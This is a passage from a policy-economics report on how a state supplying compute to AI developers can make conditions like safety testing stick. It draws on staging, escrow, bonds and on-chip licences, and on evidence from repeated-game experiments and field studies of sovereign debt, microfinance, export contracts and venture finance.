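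Making each stage larger than the last also makes the final stage more dangerous. If four stages add up to 100 and each is four times the one before, they are worth about 1, 5, 19 and 75. If the start-up committed a breach after stage 3, it would lose 75, three times as much as with equal stages. But the final stage then delivers three-quarters of the grant at once, with no later stage to withhold if the start-up commits a breach.

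Growth in computing capacity outside the programme works against the provider. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival states that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Either could secretly resume, and the other deters this by monitoring and by threatening to restart its own AI effort. In the model, a secret effort that begins at the start of the pause takes 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position, while one that begins two years in takes 5.74 months because computing capacity has kept growing.

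The shorter that time, the more monitoring the states need to catch a breach while they can still respond. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, this happens after month 10.9. Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration, and the states in the model threaten to race each other rather than refuse supplies.

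Still, a provider that reserves a fixed number of chips for a developer similarly loses leverage over time. If the developer's needs grow fourfold a year, a reserve that would cover all of them today will cover a quarter in twelve months. Meanwhile, the commercial supply that could replace it keeps growing. A promise of a fixed share of the provider's capacity would hold its value better than one of a fixed number of chips.

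### How the first grant pays for independence

A developer with a good model can sell access to it and show it to investors, both of which improve its outside option. In the four-stage example, the model the start-up has built by stage 3 might attract an offer worth only 10 less than the last stage. The start-up would then gain more from a breach worth 15 than it would lose.

A single award can quickly change a developer's position. India's largest award for a language model went to the start-up Sarvam, which the government chose from 67 applicants and promised 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That is almost 18 million GPU hours if the chips run continuously. ThePrint puts the financial and computing support at up to 2.47 billion rupees (less than $30 million).

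In June 2026, Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reported $234 million from investors, the first part of a $300 million round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. Sarvam said it would spend some of the money on compute. Nvidia and others later invested another $74 million, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI*. It is unclear how much the state's chips helped Sarvam raise this money. But a company with $300 million of new capital could survive being refused a second grant like the first. The government could still withhold contracts, since Sarvam also hopes to sell to governments and the defence sector.

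An American programme for small firms provides better evidence that a grant itself attracts investors. It awards about $150,000 at first, and winners can apply for $1 million nine months later. The economist Sabrina Howell compared firms that narrowly won a first award from the Department of Energy with firms that narrowly lost. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, she reports that the award sharply raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital. Almost 40% of winners never applied for the larger sum, and a disproportionate number of these had venture capital.

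Howell attributes this largely to the eligibility rules, which excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. The figure shows that even a much larger second award may give the funder no leverage over the firms that benefited most from the first, but it doesn't show that 40% of winners had outgrown the programme.

A model's success may not last long. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". If other models are similar, sales alone won't end a developer's need for outside support. But they add that even an unprofitable model attracts customers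 and helps a company raise money for the next one.

A provider's threat to withhold future compute is weakest soon after a successful release, when investors are keen to fund the developer, and it grows stronger as the model ages and the developer's cash runs down. This weakens the provider's leverage over a developer deciding whether to skip pre-release tests, because the developer expects to need the provider least in the months after the release.

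### What sovereign debt and foreign mines suggest

Lenders to foreign governments have long had a similar problem, because they can seize little if a government defaults. One explanation for why governments repay is that they want to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions this motive cannot support lending to small countries. Their argument depends on what a country can do with the money it keeps by not repaying.

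If a country borrows 100 in every bad year and repays 110 in the good year that follows, it can default in one good year and deposit the 110 abroad at the same 10% interest. In the next bad year it has 121, spends the 100 it would have borrowed, and has 21 left over. From then on it saves in good years what it used to repay and never needs to borrow. Default leaves it richer than repayment would, so lenders who understand this won't lend unless they have a direct sanction, such as the power to disrupt the country's trade.

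A developer could do what the country in Bulow and Rogoff's model does if it could use the gain from a breach to buy compute on the state's terms. It can do this when the state charges the market price, but not when the state subsidises compute, because the developer can't get the subsidised price elsewhere. When chips are short, the developer may not be able to buy compute with its savings at all. Bulow and Rogoff's result therefore applies best to programmes that charge close to the market price and to developers with ready access to a cloud company. It applies least to a university group whose only alternative is a long queue.

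Cole and Kehoe reply in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships with Enduring and Transient Beliefs* that the threat of losing a reputation becomes effective again if default in one relationship damages trust in others. An AI developer that also sells to the state could lose those contracts as well as its next compute allocation if it defaulted.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power once it has invested. A mining company can negotiate good terms before it invests because it can still take its money elsewhere. After it has dug the mine, which it cannot move, the host government can raise taxes or seize the property. A state that supplies compute is in the mining company's position. It can set conditions until it has supplied the compute, but afterwards the developer holds the valuable asset.

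Later research found that such bargains often held. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews studies in which foreign manufacturers, especially in high-technology industries, kept their bargaining power after they had invested. They could keep offering new products and technology, which the host country would lose if it treated them badly. Mexico's government, for example, had the most bargaining power over foreign car makers before they entered the market. The car makers' position improved once they had ties to local firms and more technology to promise.

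An AI model becomes outdated quickly, more like a car maker's technology than a copper deposit. If a developer keeps a model in breach of the conditions on its compute, competitors may surpass that model within months, and the developer will need more compute to replace it. This gives the provider some protection. However, the manufacturers in these studies owned technology that the host could not easily get elsewhere, while most states allocate chips that cloud companies also rent out. A developer therefore needs the state's compute only if compute is scarce or the state subsidises it.

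Eden and colleagues also compare two American copper companies whose mines Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and recovered almost the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing. A compute provider could similarly bring in other funders or public customers who would respond to a breach with sanctions of their own.

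### What staging costs

A stage that is too small for a useful training run may be worth nothing by itself. Suppose a competitive model takes 60 units of compute and the provider releases 25 at a time. After the first stage, the start-up has a partly trained model that nobody will buy. It can save a checkpoint and continue later, but a nine-month run takes a year if the provider pauses it between stages three times, for a month each, to check compliance. These delays matter because runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic already, according to Epoch AI.

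The provider could let work continue during a review, or make each stage large enough for a whole model. The second option creates a new problem, because the developer then has a finished product to show investors after every stage.

Each review also lets the provider change the terms for a start-up that has adapted its software to the state's machines. A developer that fears this will adapt its software less, hire fewer people and keep a second supplier, which makes the public compute less productive. Setting the conditions and the compliance test before the first stage would remove much of this risk, but not the risk of budget cuts.

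In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of venture finance, investors who fear a shortage of later funding turn to less innovative firms. They can protect a firm by giving it more money at the start, but then they lose some of the benefit of stopping a failing project early. A compute programme with an unreliable budget would face the same choice. Its most ambitious applicants would ask for their full allocation up front, and a provider that agreed would lose its leverage.

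Yet an investor may be willing to fund a project in stages but not all at once. *Staged Financing* (Neher 1999) considers an entrepreneur who needs an outside investor for a profitable venture. Once the investor has paid the whole sum, the entrepreneur can demand a larger share of the proceeds, and the investor may accept a smaller share rather than see the project abandoned. An investor who foresees this will not pay everything at the start. When the money comes in rounds, the early rounds create collateral that supports the later ones.

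Neher's argument requires each round of funding to leave behind something that would still be valuable if the entrepreneur walked out. Computing time leaves the provider with no such asset unless the contract creates one. The contract could let the provider keep a copy of each checkpoint, with the code and data needed to continue the training, and pass them to another team after a breach. This collateral would lose value quickly as newer models appeared. It would also do little against a developer that wanted to release its model early and had no wish to renegotiate.

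### What can outlast the last stage

The simplest remedy is a larger final stage, held in escrow until the developer has met the main condition. To deter a breach worth 15, the final stage must be worth 15 if enforcement is perfect, but about 46, nearly half the grant, with the probabilities in the worked example. That is a lot of compute to withhold from a start-up while it trains its model. Escrow also doesn't cover duties that continue after the compute is released, such as keeping the weights secure.

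A bond replaces the missing future compute with money. The developer deposits a sum with a third party and gets it back after the last check. If the developer forfeits the bond on every finding of breach, and the probabilities are still 0.6 for detection and 0.1 for a false finding, the bond must be at least 15/(0.6 − 0.1) = 30, or $3 million. A compliant start-up would then lose an average of $300,000 through false findings.

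Few young companies have $3 million to spare, which may be why they applied for public compute. A bank or insurer could guarantee the sum for a fee, or the provider could hold back part of any cash subsidy the programme includes.

Some remedies give the state a lasting interest in the company. South Korea has moved from staged support towards an equity investment. Shares can bring votes and access to information long after the compute is gone, but ordinary shares carry no penalty for a breach. If skipping a test makes the company more valuable, the state profits as a shareholder and has less reason to object. The contract would need to add a penalty, such as a right for the state to buy more shares at a token price after an independent finding of breach. At Sarvam's valuation, each additional 1% would be worth $15 million. This penalty grows as the developer succeeds, while the threat to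 withhold compute usually weakens.

Renewable on-chip licences could let the state keep some control after it hands over the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes AI chips with an additional "guarantee processor" that can verify how the chip is used and enforce rules on it. Updates to the rules would have limited lifetimes, so a chip could not run on outdated rules indefinitely. A compute provider could treat each renewal as another allocation, with no known last one until the chips wore out or became obsolete.

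Aarne and Petrie discuss agreements between states and warn that one bloc might exploit flaws in a licence mechanism to restrict the other's chips. A developer would have the same worry about its provider. Aarne and Petrie also point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and that ordinary chips would provide a way around the rules. Once the weights are on such chips, a lapsed licence no longer stops the developer from running the model.

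The chips covered by a licence also lose value over time. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, after three years a developer could replace its licensed chips for about 30% of their original price. A provider that relied on licences would have to keep supplying new chips to maintain its leverage.

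## Experiments on repeated dealing and conditional lending

A start-up may breach an agreement even when it knows it will lose later compute, because people don't always weigh the future as the models assume. Experimenters can test this directly by changing only the chance or value of another deal and seeing whether behaviour changes. The laboratory studies below mostly paid students small sums, while two field trials followed borrowers in South Africa and Malawi.

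### The chance of another round

Most of the laboratory work uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. On a common scale, each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 + g and the other loses ℓ. In a single round, a player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. To make the relationship open-ended, the experimenter announces a fixed chance δ that the pair will play another round.

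A player who defects gains g immediately but loses 1 in every later round if the partner never cooperates again. Self-interested players can therefore keep cooperating only if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g. This is the deterrence condition for renewals without an end date, with δ in place of the discount factor.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants played several games in a row, each lasting an uncertain number of rounds. The table gives the estimated share who cooperate in the first round when g and ℓ are both 0.5.

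| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly react to the chance of another round. Raising that chance from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth, although fewer than half of the participants played that many games. Experiments from around 1980 found only a weak effect, probably because each participant played one game under each set of conditions. A developer with its first state allocation is also a beginner in one sense, but its managers may have already learned to consider future dealings from investors who fund them in rounds.

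In the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated where the condition held and 14% where it did not, so meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Much of the remaining variation depends on ℓ, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects, which the condition does not include.

Suppose a player expects the partner either to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects. With δ = 0.875 and both g and ℓ at one third, cooperating is the better choice if the player believes there is at least a 5% chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator. With δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, that chance must be at least 80%. Both cases satisfy the condition, but Dal Bó and Fréchette report very high cooperation in the first and very low cooperation in the second.

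A developer that pays for safety tests and then doesn't receive the promised compute is like the player who loses ℓ. The more its compliance costs, the more certain it must be that the provider will deliver. This supports the weight the deterrence condition gives to the developer's beliefs. But it doesn't fully explain cooperation, and Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still call the exact determinants unclear after running a later pre-registered experiment.

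Other experiments tested whether an uncertain end affects cooperation, apart from the length of the relationship. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds. The survey reports that cooperation was significantly higher when the end was random, even though the expected length was the same. Engle-Warnick and Slonim found the same in a trust game, once players had a lot of experience.

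Two studies in the survey found no such difference in average behaviour. In one, participants played only a single repeated game, so they had no chance to learn. In the other, by Lugovskyy and colleagues, players contributed to a common pot. They gave no more overall when the end was random, but their contributions fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when they knew the end. Hiding the date of the last allocation may therefore do more to protect a provider's final conditions than to improve conduct throughout.

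### A known last round

Most public grants have a published end date, which makes them more like a game with a fixed number of rounds. Backward induction then predicts that nobody cooperates in any round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this prediction with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each game. In the "easy" version, a student gained 1 by defecting against a cooperator and lost 1.42 by cooperating with a defector. In the "difficult" version, the gain was 3 and the loss was 2.83.

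The second column below shows how sure a player must be that the partner is a conditional cooperator to benefit from cooperating at the start. The formula is ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g), where H is the number of rounds.

| Game | Certainty needed | First-round cooperation, game 1 → game 30 | Last-round cooperation, game 1 → game 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 48% → 15% | 14% → 0% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 44% → 58% | 22% → 3% |
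| Easy, 4 rounds | 42% | 45% → 45% | 18% → 0% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 57% → 88% | 26% → 9% |

Last-round cooperation almost disappeared in every version, as the theory predicts. First-round cooperation collapsed only in the short, difficult game. It rose in the long, easy game, because students learned to cooperate for several rounds and then defect near the end. Leaving aside games in which cooperation broke down at once, the round in which they most often began to defect came about one round earlier with every ten games.

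Defection spread slowly from the last round to earlier ones. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 games. In the long, easy version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after much experience, but by the thousandth game only 20% still cooperated in round 4. In the other versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10%.

No AI developer will go through thirty complete grants with the same provider, so a staged grant with a known end may deter breaches in its early stages, even though strict backward induction implies it can't. But these experiments give little reason to expect developers to meet conditions that fall due after the last allocation. Some beginners did cooperate in the last round, perhaps out of decency or confusion, but a company with lawyers and an impatient board might stop cooperating sooner.

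The experiment also helps explain why more rounds increased cooperation. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that students needed almost the same confidence in their partner to cooperate in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games, which suggests that extra rounds helped mainly by making the relationship more valuable. A provider that splits the same million GPU hours into eight stages instead of four adds reviews but no compute, so it should not expect the benefit that students got from four more rounds of earnings.

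### Traders who can refuse to deal again

A compute provider supplies compute first, then sees what the developer does, and can choose another developer next time, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma act at the same time and cannot leave. The closest laboratory counterpart is a market in which the buyer sets a price that it must pay whatever the seller delivers. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) found that buyers punished low quality by ending the relationship, which strongly affected sellers' conduct.

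Each session had 17 students and lasted 15 periods, and everyone knew when it would end. A buyer offered a price and requested a quality from 1 to 10. The seller who accepted then chose what quality to deliver. Each additional unit of quality was worth 10 to the buyer, while raising quality from 1 to 10 cost the seller a total of 18. A seller who cared only about the current deal would always deliver quality 1.

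In the main version, players kept the same identification number throughout, so a buyer could make a private offer to a seller who had performed well. In one control version, the numbers changed every period, so nobody could recognise a former partner. In the other, the experimenters enforced whatever quality the buyer requested.

The original sessions had ten sellers and seven buyers, which left at least three sellers without a deal in every period. In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) reversed the numbers so that sellers could easily find another partner. The two experiments together had 493 participants.

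| | Ten sellers, seven buyers | Seven sellers, ten buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality if buyers cannot recognise sellers | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Average quality if they can | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average quality with outside enforcement | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Average price if buyers can recognise sellers | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Buyer's average profit per deal in that version | 29 | 13 |
| Deals in relationships of six or more periods in that version | 45% | 23% |
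| Renewal offers that sellers accepted in that version | 98% | 72% |

Average quality barely changed when sellers had better alternatives. The sellers represented workers, and Brown and colleagues conclude that unemployment is not necessary to discipline workers. A compute provider should read the table more cautiously, because the chance to deal again raised quality by 3.6 points when sellers were plentiful but only by 1.8 points when they were scarce. These gains closed 60% of the gap between anonymous dealing and full enforcement in the first market and 38% in the second.

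Higher prices made up the difference, because competition forced buyers to pay more and roughly half of the sellers returned a fair share of the gains even when nobody could reward them for it later. At these prices, buyers earned less than half as much profit per deal as they did when sellers were plentiful. It is doubtful that a company would repay a generous compute grant as these sellers did, since its managers answer to investors.

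The outside option weakened the threat, as the prices show. Buyers offered their current seller more than they offered publicly to any seller, by an average of 23.5 points when sellers were plentiful and 14.6 when they were scarce. This gap is a rough measure of V − O, the amount a seller loses by moving elsewhere. Other buyers did not see how a seller had behaved in earlier deals, so a seller with a poor record could start again with a new partner, as a developer could with a cloud company that does not know about its breach.

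The students who played buyers tied renewal to past quality about as strictly when sellers were scarce as in the other market, even though a buyer who dropped a seller risked ending the period without a deal. If provider officials behaved the same way, a scarcity of good developers would not by itself make them forgive breaches. However, the buyers in the experiment had little at stake and answered to nobody for their decisions.

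Quality fell in the last few periods of both markets, and it fell earlier and further when sellers were scarce. So a good outside option and an approaching end seem to reinforce each other in lowering quality. The comparison between the two markets is less reliable than comparisons within each market, because the sessions took place in different years and each version had only four or five. The difference in the share of lasting relationships could be due to chance.

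Outside enforcement worked best in both markets and also removed the need for lasting relationships. When quality was enforceable, at least 85% of deals were between partners who did not deal again in the next period. A state has less need to threaten to withhold future compute when a court will enforce its conditions, and more when a court could not easily establish or remedy a breach.

Brown and colleagues describe later experiments that extended the design. Wu and Roe (2007) found that lasting relationships also made buyers pay the voluntary bonuses they had promised. Linardi and Camerer (2008) found that relationships could survive shocks during which some buyers could not hire, which is encouraging for a provider whose budget may be suspended for a year. Huck and colleagues (2010) found that workers tried harder when employers deferred part of their pay. Deferred pay resembles compute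 in escrow, but their experiment paired employers and workers at random, so it did not test how well deferral works when workers have other offers.

### Cheaper later loans in South Africa

Students in laboratory experiments know they are being studied, and they risk little. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, worked with a South African company that made small loans without collateral to working people. A typical loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), roughly a third of the borrower's monthly income, and lasted four months. The company normally charged between 7.75% and 11.75% interest a month.

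The company sent offers at randomly chosen interest rates to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records, and 4,348 of them took out a loan. After borrowers had completed all the paperwork, branch managers told a randomly chosen 47% of them that they would keep the same low rate on all loans for the next year as long as they stayed in good standing. The other borrowers got the low rate on the current loan only.

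Both groups in the trial had agreed to borrow, on terms drawn in the same way, before anyone mentioned the promise. Any later difference in repayment must therefore come from the effect of the promise on borrowers, not from the promise having attracted different borrowers.

Borrowers with the promise defaulted 13% to 21% less than the average, depending on the measure. The share of months in which they were behind on payments fell by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 22%. The share of loans in collection, usually after three missed payments, fell by 2.5 points from an average of 12%.

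The borrowers who responded were those with the most to lose by defaulting. Each percentage point off the monthly rate on future loans reduced default by about 4%, while the promise of a very small discount had almost no effect. Lowering the rate on the current loan had a weak effect that was statistically insignificant on most measures. For compute, this suggests that a provider should offer less in the first allocation and more in later ones.

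The average discount was 3.5 percentage points a month, which saves at most 140 rand, or $21, on a further four-month loan of the typical size. More than half of such clients normally borrowed again within a year. So a small but quite likely benefit changed behaviour even though every borrower already faced debt collectors, court summonses and a bad credit report. Most of the default remained, however. The trial tested a promised discount and did not include a threat to refuse later loans.

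### Fingerprints in Malawi

The trial in Malawi concerned a lender's ability to refuse new loans. The state-owned lender wanted to deny them to farmers who had defaulted, but it couldn't reliably identify those farmers. Many people had no formal identity papers, so a defaulter could apply again under another name. The lender relied on its loan officers to remember defaulters, but it regularly moved those officers to other districts. The typical officer in the study had been at the branch for only two years.

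Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, studied farmers who applied for loans of seed, fertiliser and other supplies to grow paprika. In randomly chosen farmers' clubs, members gave a fingerprint with their application. The farmers learned that the lender could use the fingerprint to look up their credit history and might share it with other lenders.

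Fingerprinting raised repayment only among the borrowers most likely to default, presumably because most low-risk farmers would have repaid anyway. The researchers predicted each applicant's risk from characteristics recorded before the loan, using data on the farmers who gave no fingerprint. Two months after the due date, farmers in the riskiest fifth had repaid 92.2% of their loans if they were fingerprinted and 66.7% if they were not.

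Fingerprinted farmers also asked for smaller loans, and the riskier ones diverted fewer of the supplies to other crops. Because the farmers gave their fingerprints before borrowing, Giné and colleagues can't fully separate better behaviour from a change in who borrowed how much. Loan officers approved and supervised both groups in the same way, so the improvement came from the farmers' response to a more believable threat. The researchers estimate the benefits were 2.34 times the costs.

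Providers can usually identify an AI company, though its founders could apply again through a new one. The more useful parallel is with the lender that lost its knowledge of borrowers when staff moved. If a ministry keeps no record of late reports or missed tests, or if another agency runs the next programme, the developer can expect its breach to be forgotten. A shared register of past compliance would serve the same purpose as the fingerprint. It would probably change the conduct of careless or opportunistic developers most and have little effect on those that already comply.

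The farmers had few alternatives. Only 6.7% had received any formal loan in the year before, and the state lender was the largest source of such loans. The result is weak evidence about a start-up that can rent chips from several companies.

### What changes with a few large developers

The experiments are good evidence that the prospect of later dealings causes better conduct, at least among individuals whose conduct the other side can observe. Buyers in the laboratory markets saw the exact quality of every delivery, and the lenders knew whether a payment had arrived. A compute provider can check a final report about as easily, but the security of a model's weights is harder to check, so the measured effects are a better guide to compliance with reporting duties than with security requirements.

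The lenders also had little to lose by refusing further loans. An officer in the Malawian study issued an average of 104 loans. A lender that drops one defaulter out of a hundred borrowers loses about 1% of its portfolio, while a compute programme with five developers loses a fifth if it drops one. None of these experiments gave the enforcing side a political stake in the success of the party it was supposed to punish, so they cannot show how often a compute provider with such a stake would carry out its threat, or how soon developers would notice if it didn't.

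Large developers can also influence the rules. A leading AI company can ask a ministry to extend a deadline or narrow a safety test, whereas a farmer could not ask the lender to redefine default. The company can also wait for a rival government to make a better offer. Either response would weaken the threat to withhold future compute, even if the government never formally forgave a breach.

A provider with many academic users could run its own version of the South African trial. After the award, it could promise a random half of them faster access next year if they filed their final report on time. If 30% normally file late and the promise cuts this to 24%, the trial would need about 850 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Programmes that support a handful of large developers have too few participants for such a trial, so evidence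 on those relationships has to come from non-randomised cases.

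## Field studies of export contracts, venture finance and conditional loans

Exporters, investors and development banks have long dealt with partners that could take the goods or the money and then break a promise. Researchers did not assign these relationships at random, so field studies are less able than experiments to separate cause from coincidence. But the firms and governments in these studies have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and the development banks are public funders under political pressure, as a compute provider would be.

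### What Kenyan rose growers gave up to keep a buyer

A Kenyan rose grower can sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices change from week to week, or directly to a foreign wholesaler at a price usually fixed for the season. Courts can do little to enforce the direct deals, because a wholesaler can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in bad condition. In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) surveyed 74 growers and found that only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery dates.

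Growers often have the most to gain from breaking a contract around Valentine's Day, when auction prices jump. Suppose a grower has promised a wholesaler 200,000 roses at 10 cents each and the auction is paying 16 cents. Selling at auction would bring in an extra €12,000 but probably end the relationship. If the grower delivers anyway, it must value keeping the wholesaler at least €12,000 more than selling at auction from then on. In the deterrence condition, any gain from breach that a party passes up is a lower bound on V − O.

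Macchiavello and Morjaria made this calculation for 189 relationships, using four years of customs records on every rose shipment from Kenya. For each relationship, they found the week of the season in which the roses would have fetched the most at auction. In the average relationship, future trade was worth at least 1.6 weeks of ordinary revenue to the grower and at least 2.7 weeks to the wholesaler, which could have kept the roses without paying.

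These floors are low, but the true values may not be much higher. When auction prices in the peak week were 10% above the level expected for the season, the two sides traded about 9% fewer roses, but high prices did not cause more relationships to end. The two sides seem to have kept their orders just small enough for the promise to hold. A compute provider whose threat is weak could likewise ask for less, since a developer that would skip a three-month safety test might still accept a three-week one.

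The relationships also became more valuable with age. Within the same relationship, 10% more past shipments was associated with about 6% more value. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to wholesalers learning which growers were reliable. They tested this explanation using the ethnic violence that broke out in some growing regions after the disputed election of December 2007. Farms there lost half of their workers on average and could not serve all their buyers. They cut their auction sales by about half but their direct deliveries by only about 16%, although the auctions were paying more than most wholesalers.

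During the violence, growers' deliveries held up better the longer they had dealt with a wholesaler, up to about 500 past shipments, but worse beyond that. The proposed reason is that wholesalers already had firm opinions of their oldest suppliers, which one failure would hardly change. A developer with a clean ten-year record may likewise think that record has lowered w, the chance of refusal after a breach such as a late safety report.

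There is some evidence that buyers dropped unreliable growers. In the violent regions, 16 of 94 relationships had ended by the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere, and growers that had delivered less were more likely to lose their buyer. But some growers may have stopped selling for their own reasons. The study is much better evidence on V − O than on w, because it mostly infers the value of a relationship from promises that growers kept. It also assumes that the roses could have been sold at auction at the going price, and customs records give the roses' weight but not their variety.

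A provider could use the same method. Suppose a start-up turned down $500,000 for exclusive rights to a model that it had promised to publish. If it refused only because it hoped for renewal, it expected to lose at least $500,000 by breaking the promise. With the probabilities from the earlier worked example, V − O would then be at least $1.54 million. In one respect, a provider has less leverage than a rose buyer, because it may have to wait longer to punish a broken promise. The average grower shipped to its buyer three times a week, so punishment could start within days, while a developer may not apply for its next allocation until a year later.

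### More buyers and weaker promises in Rwanda

In Rwanda the same two economists studied what happens when the outside option improves. Coffee cherries rot within hours of picking, so farmers sell them to a nearby mill or process them at home and get a lower price. Many mills also lend farmers money and supplies before the harvest, help with loans afterwards, and pay part of the price weeks later as a "second payment", which farmers like because they find it hard to save. Either side can cheat, the farmer by taking the loan and selling to a rival mill, or the mill by keeping the second payment.

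The second payment is a little like compute in escrow, since one side holds back something the other has earned. The recipient also has reason to worry about q, the chance that a promised reward arrives. In a 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who reported second payments said a mill had defaulted on one.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, surveyed nearly every mill working in the 2012 harvest and about 880 farmers, and scored each mill on how far it used these arrangements. New mills may open where farmers are skilled or where the existing mill is badly run, so simply comparing mills with many and few competitors would mislead. The researchers instead used criteria for siting mills that a programme coordinated by the American aid agency had drawn up in the early 2000s, such as being within 3 kilometres of a spring and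 1 kilometre of a road. Nobody could apply the criteria at the time for lack of maps. Macchiavello and Morjaria collected the data and calculated how many good sites lay 5 to 10 kilometres from each mill, holding constant the land closer in. Mills surrounded by more good sites have more competitors because of geography.

Each additional competitor within 10 kilometres lowered a mill's score by 0.28 standard deviations, whereas the simple comparison gives only 0.12. The average mill already had six or seven competitors, and the effect looks weaker where there were fewer than four, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a developer that could previously turn only to the state gets its first commercial offer.

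Competition lowered the score in two ways. The researchers divided the land around each mill into quarters. A new mill in a farmer's own quarter, where the farmer could sell to it, lowered the score by 0.34. A new mill in another quarter, mostly out of the farmer's reach, lowered it by 0.22. This happens because the new mill takes business from the old one, which then has less future profit to protect and may not survive to pay what it owes. The difference of 0.12 is the effect of the farmer's temptation to sell to the new mill, and the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.09).

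For compute, a cheap cloud contract raises O for the developer that gets it. Such contracts can also indirectly lower q for developers that received no offer. If the strongest developers leave a public programme for commercial suppliers, the programme may lose political support, and those that remain will doubt next year's allocation.

Farmers did not gain from having more mills to choose from. Each new mill raised the price of cherries by only about 1% and cut farmers' coffee revenue by about 8%, because farmers no longer trusted mills to pay them later and so processed more of the crop at home. Macchiavello and Morjaria warn against reading this as a case for monopoly. It also would not justify a state keeping developers away from cloud companies to make its threats more effective.

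The study rests on the assumption that good mill sites a few kilometres away affect farmers only through competition. The 2019 survey supports this, since farmers near such sites had no better wages, other income or access to savings accounts. A larger limitation for this report is that the score measures whether mills and farmers used these arrangements, not how often either side broke its promises.

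### Why venture investors find it easy to stop

Venture investors buy shares in young companies and usually pay in rounds, deciding before each one whether to continue. In 1995 the economist Paul Gompers examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to see when investors monitored them most closely. Investors checked more often in industries with few tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, that they could sell if a company failed. They also checked more often in industries where companies spent heavily on research, and in those where the stock market valued companies far above their accounting value, a sign that most of the value lay in future growth.

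An AI start-up that rents its chips closely fits this description. It owns little besides its model and its staff's knowledge, so a provider that followed venture practice would review it often. Frequent reviews raise p, the chance of discovering a breach before the next decision on compute, if the reviewer looks for breaches. A venture investor, by contrast, looks mainly at whether the company is likely to succeed.

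The pattern does not establish why investors provide money in stages. Neher's theory, in which early rounds create collateral for later ones, would probably also predict more rounds when a company has few assets to seize. Risky companies may differ from safe ones in other ways that affect how they raise money. The frequency of reviews does not show whether they improved founders' behavior.

In Gompers's account, investors keep the option to stop funding projects that have little chance of going public. Their threat to stop is believable because, by that point, they would rather save the money than pay for another round. A compute provider is in the same position when a developer misses a technical milestone so badly that more compute would be wasted.

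Breaking a safety condition, however, can make a start-up a more attractive investment, for example if it skips its tests and wins a million users in a month. An investor would be eager to fund the next round, and a ministry that wanted a successful national AI company might be too. Venture finance is therefore evidence that w can be high when a breach makes the recipient look worse, but it gives little reason to expect a high w when a breach leaves the recipient's prospects intact or improves them.

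Investors can also react in other ways, because their contracts often give them board seats, votes and a first claim on the proceeds of a sale. Some of these rights grow if the company does badly. Investors can replace the founder and keep the company, while a provider that has only compute to offer can only renew, renew on worse terms or refuse.

### Loans that the World Bank paid out anyway

Development lending is the closest precedent for a state that hands out compute on conditions. In the 1980s the World Bank began lending to governments on a large scale in return for policy changes, such as lower budget deficits or freer trade. It paid out many of these "structural adjustment" loans in instalments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency, also reviews a borrower's policies before releasing more money. Both lenders deal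 with the same governments repeatedly, so they could in principle withhold the next instalment or the next loan.

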